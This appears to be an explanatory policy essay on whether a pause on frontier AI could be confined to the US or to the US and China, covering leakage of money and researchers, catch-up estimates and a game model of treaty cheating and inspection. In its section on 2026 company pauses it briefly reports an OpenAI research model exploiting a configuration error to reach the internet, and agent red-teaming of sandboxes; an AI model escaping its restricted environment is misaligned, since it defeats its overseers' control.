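# Can a pause on frontier AI be limited to a few states? Controls on investment and on the movement of researchers

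## What a pause on frontier AI is, and which countries its supporters want in it

A pause on frontier AI is a proposed binding stop on developing AI beyond a stated limit. "Frontier AI" covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. A small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do this work at great expense. Supporters of a pause fear that these companies will build systems that nobody can control before anyone has learned how to make them safe. The pause they ask for might last six months or have no fixed end. Supporters also differ a good deal on which countries it should cover, and some don't specify any.

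A law needs a limit that inspectors can check, and the usual choice is a compute threshold. This is a legal limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) used to train a model. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its proposal would also cover models with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and any model likely to outperform GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. PauseAI's *Implementing a Pause internationally* puts the hardware behind GPT-4 at 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips costing about $10,000 each. At the chip's peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about fifteen days. In practice it would need several weeks, because chips seldom run at their peak.

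Some proposals set more than one threshold. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), member states would agree not to develop any system above a "Moratorium Threshold", and a separate "Danger Threshold" would require them to regulate. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* therefore includes a procedure for lowering the threshold over time.

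Pacing is milder than a pause because it slows development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A permanent ban is harsher than a pause, and Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill of September 2026, contains both. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Its pause would cover advanced AI below that level and end once a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial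 superintelligence* (2026).

Campaigners do not always distinguish a pause from a ban. PauseAI says that by a pause it means "an international ban on the creation of a superintelligent AI", yet its proposal sets the limit at GPT-4, far below superintelligence, and would lift it once developers know how to build superintelligent systems safely and keep them under democratic control. In 2026 every leading model is well past GPT-4, so the proposal, read literally, would forbid training successors to products already on sale. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave most current work unaffected.

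A national pause binds one country, a bilateral pause binds only the United States and China, and a global pause binds every country able to build frontier AI. Both of the limited forms leave third countries outside the pause, and work, money or people could move there. Leakage is the part of the stopped activity that moves to these countries instead of ending. People who expect little leakage can accept a pause in one or two countries, but those who expect a lot have to either widen the pause or control what crosses the border.

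### Whom the main calls address

Several of the best-known calls for a pause do not name any country. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, but did not say which governments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He has since changed his view of a slowdown, and now thinks an extra year or two would be well worth having.

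The same institute's Statement on Superintelligence, of October 2025, is no more specific about which countries it should cover. It had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can go ahead safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. This is closer to an open-ended pause than to the permanent prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill. A single national parliament or a conference of every state could adopt this wording unchanged. The vagueness probably helped to gather signatures, but nobody can cite the statement as support for a particular scope.

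In a September 2026 statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories, rather than countries, to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. The framework would cover the companies that joined it, wherever they were based.

PauseAI is much more explicit, and asks for both national pauses now and a global one. In October 2024 it wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", and singled out the United States, or even California alone, as home to virtually all the leading companies. But it conceded that no country or company will risk its competitive advantage "for a long time" while others carry on, and concluded that the pause must be global. Every member state of the United Nations would have to sign the proposed treaty. The treaty would create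 an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to approve large training runs.

These two demands are compatible if the national pause is a brief first step. The phrase "for a long time" suggests that it is, though PauseAI doesn't specify how long a country should pause alone. The group also seems to have softened its position on unanimity. In a later version, dated February 2025 and preserved in a copy outside the group's own site, PauseAI (2025) calls US and Chinese involvement "crucial" and wants a treaty process that no single country can veto, though it still asks for "buy-in from all countries".

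Sanders and Casar propose a similar approach in a bill. Their pause would bind people and companies under American law, and their summary of the bill doesn't make it conditional on other countries acting. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls that prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". The national pause would therefore come first, with a global ban as the declared aim of foreign policy.

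Other proposals start from the two leading powers, the United States and China. The post *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" of March 2025. It recommends that states regulate development above a compute threshold, and that a network of AI safety institutes have authority to halt development where they find the risks unacceptable. The treaty would need both countries as parties to be effective. A pause limited to the two would also depend on whether their participation was sufficient, which is a harder question.

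The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 signatories soon afterwards. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories say that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. Their only request is that the United States support "an international effort" to develop those tools. They do not list the countries that should take part, and they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

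Press accounts described the letter's request differently. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described a request for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", which is close to the text. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) went slightly further than the text, describing a petition for an international framework capable of throttling AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted its own treaty against superintelligence, thought the letter too timid. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the text "softpedaling" and objected to phrases such as "may need". Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, since it let people who disagree about the size of the danger all sign. The vagueness also leaves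 the letter as compatible with a two-country pause as with a worldwide one.

Of these texts, Amodei's essay of September 2026 gives the most detail about which countries would take part, though it proposes pacing rather than a pause. His plan has three steps. First, Anthropic alone gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". He says the steps need not come strictly in this order.

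China is the main difficulty in Amodei's slowdown plan. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also backs tighter limits on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026) gives Beijing's response in the headline *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The essay does include a pause, however. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

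Amodei does not seem to expect the top level soon. In a second essay, dated 30 November 2026, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). One reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build it first. For the companies he does want to slow down, he prefers limits on capability to caps on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A regulator would block a model that passed a certain level of ability without a matching gain in safety. He also believes that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has enough of a lead over China and enough other means of holding it back. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If they are right, pacing by the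 democracies alone could last as long as that lead does.

### Dean Ball's five questions

In March 2026 Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, put five questions to people who want to pause or stop AI. By July he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. The questions appear in full in *A bilateral AI pause?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Ball supposes that the advocates have secured the agreement they want between the United States and China, and asks what else they would need.

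He first asks how the pause would end. What measurable condition would the two governments set in advance, who would decide whether they had met it, and what would happen if they disagreed? Existing calls for a pause answer these questions only in part. PauseAI would leave approvals to an international agency, and the Sanders–Casar bill leaves them to an American one, which Beijing would have no reason to obey. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a condition but doesn't say who would judge whether it had been met. Neither of two states can outvote the other, so unless they name an outside body to decide, either could declare the pause over if they disagreed.

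The next two questions concern leakage. Ball asks whether the United States would need capital controls, which are state limits on moving money across the border, to stop American investors from funding chip factories, data centres or AI laboratories in third countries. He then asks whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and semiconductor engineers to keep them from joining ventures elsewhere, and if not, how else the two states would keep them. Revoking passports is a severe form of exit control, a rule that people need the state's permission to leave the country. In both questions, Ball assumes that enough money and skill would leave to matter. He also names drastic measures in both, though a government might use lighter ones, such as requiring investors to report certain investments or requiring a licence for certain kinds of work abroad.

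Ball then asks how advocates should deal with the fact that such measures are "common features of autocratic regimes". This is especially awkward for PauseAI, which wants a pause partly to keep AI under democratic control. For the objection to hold, however, a democracy that uses these measures must become more like an autocracy. Whether it does depends on how many people the rule covers, how long it lasts and whether a court can overturn it.

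His last question is whether the agreement should therefore be global, signed by every country or at least by those that could in theory host large data centres. "Probably Vanuatu doesn't need to be on board", he says. Such an agreement would need fewer signatories than PauseAI's proposed treaty of all United Nations members, and it is close to the definition of a global pause given above.

No pause advocate is known to have replied directly to the five questions as a set. Advocates have written little about money or travel. PauseAI lists "financial intelligence" among the ways to detect forbidden training runs, and it would consider limits on publishing new training algorithms, but its proposal contains no rule on investing abroad or leaving the country. The Sanders–Casar summary provides for up to 20 years in prison for anyone who tries to "violate or circumvent" the pause, but does not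 specify whether an engineer who takes a job overseas has circumvented it.

Ball himself comes closest to answering which countries a pause would need to include. When he signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, he wrote in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with", and that other countries the two would obviously sway could join as well. But he was writing about slowing development, and his questions in March were about a pause or a stop. A company that slows down still employs its researchers and offers investors a return, so researchers and investors have less reason to go abroad than they would if the work were illegal at home.

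## A pause in one country

If the United States paused first, as the Sanders–Casar bill proposes, developers in China and elsewhere could carry on until their own governments agreed to stop them. The value of the pause depends on leakage and on catch-up time, the time developers outside the pause need to reach the level at which the Americans stopped. Several groups have estimated how far followers lag behind the American frontier. Nobody has measured leakage in AI, because no country has paused.

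### How the work could move

Work can leak abroad through published ideas and open models, chips, money, people, and firms that relocate. Ideas and open models are the hardest for a government to contain, because much of the material is already abroad. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and a US law can't recall the copies. Developers abroad also learn from closed American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likens all this to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. Chinese laboratories adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, train on the same specialised datasets and read the same blog posts about promising techniques. Spies can also steal secrets or a model's parameters.

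During a pause, American companies would need fewer chips, though they would still need many to run existing models for customers. Chipmakers would look for other buyers, and developers in other countries could get chips sooner or more cheaply unless export controls blocked the sales. A company subject to the pause might also rent machines abroad and run a forbidden training job on them remotely.

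Investors could likewise move their money to laboratories in third countries. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and if investors moved a twentieth of that sum, it would be about $4 billion. Researchers who leave take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed, though how many would go is disputed. A firm that relocates could take its staff, code and models together, but not its data centres, so it would need a host country with enough power and chips.

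Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. When one country taxes carbon, some steel and cement production moves to countries that don't. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. Branger and Quirion pooled 25 economic studies in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2014). Without a carbon charge at the border, typical estimates ran from 5 to 25 per cent, with a mean of 14. These figures come from economic models rather than observations of factories, but they suggest that most of the emissions cut remains when a country acts alone.

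That conclusion may not carry over to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so if a country cuts 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 as a result, the world still emits 86 tonnes less. With frontier AI, the main danger comes from the most capable system that anyone builds. If 14 per cent of the paused work moved abroad, it could defeat the whole pause if it were enough to build that system, and would matter little otherwise. Ideas also differ from cement because a follower that relied on copying the leader may slow down when the leader stops. Leakage through ideas could therefore be negative, meaning less progress abroad than if the leader had carried on.

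### How long rivals would need

The best-known estimate for an American pause comes from MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write there that the United States pausing alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This is a rough judgement from a passage on strategy, not a measurement. Six months is their estimate of how long the American lead would last. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, so the danger they fear might come much later.

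Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap always between four and fourteen months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models from any country have trailed the most capable closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its analysis of earlier models had put that lag at three months.

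The four-month figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points. It says the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. Part of the mismatch probably arises because new releases raise scores in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this: comparing the follower with the next leading model above its score, comparing it with the next one below, or fitting smooth lines through both series. scaling01 prefers the smooth lines because the other two methods overstate or understate the lag.

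In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models on cyberattack skills alone. AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model four months older. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

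AISI warns against applying these results to other abilities. The results also do not show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later test suggests that open models had not done so by July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, performed significantly below the latest frontier models. The Decoder reported that it was still the best open-weight model on those tests so far.

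Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, puts the lead of Anthropic's best model at 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and calls the gap between the two countries "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported. A percentage lead is hard to compare with a lag in months, however, because even a small difference in score can take a long time to close if both sides are improving slowly.

All the lags measured in months look backwards, to when an American model first reached the level that a follower has now reached. Catch-up time is about the future, and a simple formula gives a first estimate:

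catch-up time = gap ÷ follower's yearly progress

In Epoch's table of scores, two leading open models from China show a gain of 9.4 points in just under eleven months, or about 10.5 points a year. DeepSeek-R1, in its version of 28 May 2025, scored 142.2, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026. If American developers stopped 8 points ahead, Chinese developers advancing at that rate would need 8 ÷ 10.5 = 0.76 years, or about nine months, to catch up. The result depends on the starting point. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.8, and measuring from there gives a gain of about 7.9 points a year and a catch-up time of twelve months.

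Suppose that half of the 10.5 points came from copying American work, and that all copying ended on the first day of the pause. Progress would fall to 5.25 points a year, and catch-up time would double to 18 months. ChinaTalk estimates a similar doubling, but in how far China lags behind rather than in catch-up time. It puts the lag at six to seven months, and says it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow the American ones so closely.

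But followers could keep copying after the pause began, because the models and papers that American companies had already released would still exist. Only work that the companies had kept to themselves would be out of reach. Catching up might therefore still take about nine months, and the followers would slow down only after that, when they had to make their own discoveries. To get the full eighteen months, the United States would also have to cut off foreign access to its existing models, which it couldn't do for open ones. Leakage through money and people would speed the followers up. If it raised their progress to the frontier's old rate of 14 points a year, they would close the gap in about seven months, which is near the estimate by Scher and colleagues.

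A government might be unwilling to use even that much time. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she infers from current policy that the answer is "the larger, the better". If she is right, political pressure to resume would build well before any Chinese model caught up.

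### Belrose's argument about laxer countries

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, partly because it would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. She assumes that a pause would not be international in practice. In her view, every state could gain economically and militarily by staying out, or by signing and then cheating, and governments would not all come to believe that AI is as hard to control as the pessimists think. Scher and colleagues agree that a partial pause would fail. They conclude that the halt must extend to all countries, and they expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly all the others. The two sides largely agree about what happens when one country stops alone, and disagree mainly about whether diplomacy could get the other countries to join.

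Belrose then predicts that governments outside the pause would compete for the work, encouraging investment and research to leap ahead while they could, so more countries would matter. One critic replied that her predictions are inconsistent. She imagines a fairly relaxed pause that leaves hardware alone and lets firms move easily, but also states so alarmed that they might go to war over a data centre abroad. A government that alarmed would first try sanctions and diplomatic pressure, which countries close to the United States would find hard to resist. This reply works better for Canada than for China, which already has the strongest developers outside the United States and has long withstood American pressure.

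Belrose also expects the least cautious researchers to join laboratories abroad, which remote work would let many of them do from home. Illegal laboratories in the country with the pause could use foreign hardware to avoid detection. Critics answered that moving a laboratory is harder than moving a researcher, because large data centres need suitable sites and few countries have many. Some of the obvious sites are in countries that might copy American law. But a researcher can use a data centre from another continent, so this objection does little to answer her point about remote work.

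The argument also depends on the work abroad being more dangerous than the work it replaces. Belrose assumes that countries outside the pause would care less about safety, which is plausible for a government that has just refused to pause. But while a careless foreign laboratory was catching up, it would mostly be building models no more capable than those American companies already had, and American researchers would know something about how such models go wrong. The extra danger would become serious once the laboratory's models surpassed those that American companies had when the pause began.

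Finally, Belrose argues that progress abroad sets a deadline for the pause and makes a gradual end unlikely. Chips would keep improving during the pause. She assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes it sixteen times greater after ten. If the pause then ended suddenly, developers could use all that power at once, and capabilities might jump faster than anyone could test them. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but at the same rate the gain is about 15 per cent over six months and 32 per cent over a year. By her own argument, a national pause is unlikely to outlast the American lead. If followers catch up as quickly as the estimates suggest, it would end long before better chips could cause a large jump.

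Belrose also objected that a pause would confine safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. This mattered a good deal in 2023, but it is a weaker objection now, because a pause at the level of late-2026 models would let them study much more capable systems. Her point about leakage does not depend on the year, and I know of no reply that answers it in the case of China.

### The case for going first

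A national pause might still be worthwhile if it changed what other countries did. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. A pause can be a stronger signal than a warning because it means giving up part of a lead, while a government can issue a warning it doesn't believe and lose nothing. Chinese officials might still read the pause as weakness, or as a temporary result of American politics.

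Lifland's pause would end if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race for superintelligence. The United States would then resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down by other means. This limits what the United States could lose by going first, but it also leaves it in a weak bargaining position. China could prolong the talks while its companies caught up, and the American threat to resume would become less worrying each month. A fixed deadline for the talks, well before China could catch up, would help. So would a promise to stop on the day that China stops, which would require the United States to give up nothing in the meantime, though a country that makes only this promise isn't really going first.

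Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the risk of falling behind is smaller than estimates in months suggest. He puts the American advantage in AI computing power at nine to one, and argues that this matters more than a few months of research because, as AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at the same time. His argument is about pacing, but it is also relevant to a short pause, because the United States would still own the chips when it resumed. He considers several ways the advantage could fail, including China pooling its chips when America cannot and export controls breaking down.

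The remaining argument for going first is that followers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk examines it for measures milder than a pause, such as limits on computing power and longer safety tests before release. Suppose Chinese laboratories gain six months of progress by following the Americans. If American companies then held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new material to copy, and the true gap might hardly change. This result depends on American companies continuing to improve their models in private. In a pause they would stop, so their lead would shrink even if China slowed down considerably.

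### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026, and their rivals' behaviour provides a small test of these arguments. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company suspended training and internal use of its most capable models and resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. To tighten security during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

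Anthropic's delay is longer but narrower. In November the company put off pretraining its next flagship model until at least January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. UA.News reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that smaller internal research continues and will make up for part of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

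OpenAI's rivals had good reason to follow its pause, since the four biggest American laboratories had all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September, about a week before OpenAI stopped (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Yet Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, during OpenAI's pause. It released another model on 7 October, and Google announced a new workplace agent the next day, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. These launches are weak evidence about training, because companies train models well before they sell them. When Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Neither Lotz nor UA.News reports that OpenAI delayed any training in response.

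One measure, giving outside evaluators the access that employees have, did spread. After Amodei promised it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. This gives some support to the idea that a company can set a norm by acting first, but a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by stopping work. Each company made its return to training depend on its own security, not on what its rivals did, so the pauses did not test a conditional offer.

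The companies' pauses were also too short to show whether investment and researchers would move abroad. At 10.5 points a year, a follower would gain about 0.3 points in 11 days and 1.2 in six weeks, too little to close a gap of 8 points. Investors and engineers who expected work to resume within weeks had little reason to go abroad. A national pause would remove one pressure that both companies faced, because it would also bind their American competitors, but Chinese developers could continue.

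## A pause agreed by the United States and China

If China stopped on the same day as the United States, the American lead would stop shrinking. The two governments would no longer be racing each other, so their pause could last longer than the six to twelve months that an American lead might allow. Developers in third countries could still continue, using whatever American and Chinese money and staff reached them. Each government would also need to know that the other had really stopped, a problem that a country pausing alone does not have.

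*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a pact could survive the temptation to cheat. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers the model as a test for Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In Gan's main example, cooperation can hold for about a year and a half, much less than the five years of Plan A's pause.

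### How a leader that stops stays ahead

The follower in Gan's model does research of its own and also picks up ideas from the leader, which he calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it adds a lot when the gap is wide and almost nothing when it is narrow:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and the follower gains 1 point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Dividing the gap by the speed gives six months, which Gan calls the raw lead. If the leader stops, however, the follower soon has less to learn from it. By the time the gap has halved, diffusion adds only 0.4 points a month and total progress has dropped to 0.6. Near the end the follower has little more than its own 0.2. It needs about twelve months in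 all, twice the raw lead. The general formula is:

catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm and u is diffusion divided by the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops, which is 4 in the example. The ratio is close to 1 for a follower that learns almost nothing from the leader, and it rises with u. If half of China's progress came from copying, the ratio would raise the nine-month estimate for an American pause to about twelve and a half months, because the copying would fade gradually instead of continuing at full strength or stopping at once.

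Gan assumed the figure of twelve months. He took a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In his full model, where computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, diffusion must initially supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress. He has no direct measurement of that share.

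The model also gives a rough estimate of how much China's agreement would add to an American pause. Gan again takes a starting assumption from the AI Futures Project, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the leader develops at full speed. In his simulation, the chance is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for twelve months and spends the time on safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause. China's participation therefore makes very little difference in the first year. But the leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for more than twelve months. The two countries could pause together for longer, which lowers the risk to 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36.

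Gan reaches these low figures by assuming that the first country to build AI better than any human scientist somehow ends the danger from the other country's programme, perhaps by a defensive intervention. If the slower programme instead runs to completion, a 24-month joint pause leaves the chance of catastrophe at 79 per cent.

### When cheating would pay

Gan then treats the pact as a game in which each government either pauses or secretly carries on. He gives each outcome a score that combines the chance of avoiding catastrophe, the value of controlling the technology and the cost of developing it. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both carry on. If only one carries on, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without inspections, each government does better by carrying on whatever the other does, so both carry on and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

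Inspectors can change this if they find the secret programme in time. The other country would then restart, and both would be back in the race, which is worth 1.0. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 if it is not discovered in time and 1.0 if it is, and it stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent. Inspectors have to find the programme within the catch-up time, because after that the cheat is already ahead. The shorter the catch-up time, the more intensively they have to work to have the same chance.

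Neither country will spend more on inspections than it gains from the pause, so Gan's condition for cooperation is that the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country's gain. In his example, that gain is 1.5, the difference between 2.5 and 1.0, and the condition requires a response time of at least 6.9 months. Gan proves only that a pause is possible when the condition holds, and the two governments may still race if each expects the other to.

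The response time shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has as far to go as on the first day, but its own research is four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. In month 18, each country's payoff after paying for enough monitoring would still be 1.04, slightly more than the race is worth. The response time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. By month 24 the payoff would be 0.70, and both countries would refuse to pay for the monitoring.

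A government that watched only the gap between American and Chinese models would see no change during this time. Gan's result comes from growing computing power, so a pact that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep the response time from shrinking. But the two countries would have to give up much more, because the same chips also run existing models for customers.

The date moves a good deal when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

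| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot hold even at the start |
| A country needs two months to restart after discovering cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
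| The time to answer cheating by the leader shrinks as well | 12.4 |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of control after a race, not half | 10.8 |

In Gan's simulation, joint safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. When he applies the same proportional cut to the game, the pause becomes worth slightly more to both countries and cheating becomes slightly less tempting, so a response time of 5.4 months is enough. The benefit disappears if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 per cent.

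If monitoring cost half as much, the pact could last for nearly all of the planned 36 months. Gan's game no longer applies after month 31.8, because so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating rival could overtake it. Unlike the other results, this one does not mark a breakdown in cooperation.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and he describes the dates as conditional boundaries rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. He also chose the cost of monitoring. Halving it almost removes the problem and doubling it rules the pact out, so a government cannot use the model to judge whether eighteen months is realistic. The direction of the effect is more certain, because a later start always means a faster catch-up as long as computing power grows and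 the two frontiers stay frozen.

When Gan's model is applied to the United States and China, the most doubtful input is how much research the follower can do alone. Gan assumes that the follower does its own research at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. Parrack's nine-to-one ratio would give China about 11 per cent of American computing power. On Gan's rule that speed rises with the square root of computing power, Chinese research would then run at a third of the American pace. Gan calculates that cooperation fails after month 8.0 if the follower's speed is 27 per cent of the leader's, and after month 2.5 if it is 42 per cent. If Parrack's ratio is right and Chinese developers use their chips as well as American developers do, a bilateral pause would fail between those two dates. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would last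 more than a year.

In the model, a government can also be deterred from cheating even though it would probably succeed. To remove the incentive to cheat at the start of the pause, inspectors need to be good enough to find a secret programme after 31 months on average. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A cautious rival might want that figure to be no higher than 10 per cent. By Gan's formula, this would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for in his example.

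Cooperation in Gan's game also depends on how dangerous governments think a pause and a race are. He supposes that they see a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe under a pause and 40 per cent in a race, but his own simulation gives 2.3 and 80 per cent. If governments believed the simulation, a country that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, and its rival, knowing this, would have no reason to fear discovery. The threat to restart becomes believable after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If governments thought the danger much smaller, they would value the pause less and pay for less monitoring. When full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk, cooperation fails almost at once.

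Finally, Gan counts a follower as having won once it passes the frozen leader. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes a leader that keeps waiting, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. A temporary lead matters only if a country can do something decisive with it, such as disabling its rival's programme. If it can't, a pact would be much safer from Chinese cheating than the dates imply.

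### Who would end the pause

Besides guarding against cheating, the two governments would have to settle Ball's first question, how the pause would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. None of them specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a country may leave before the treaty has achieved its aim, so negotiators would have to devise their own criteria for ending a pause.

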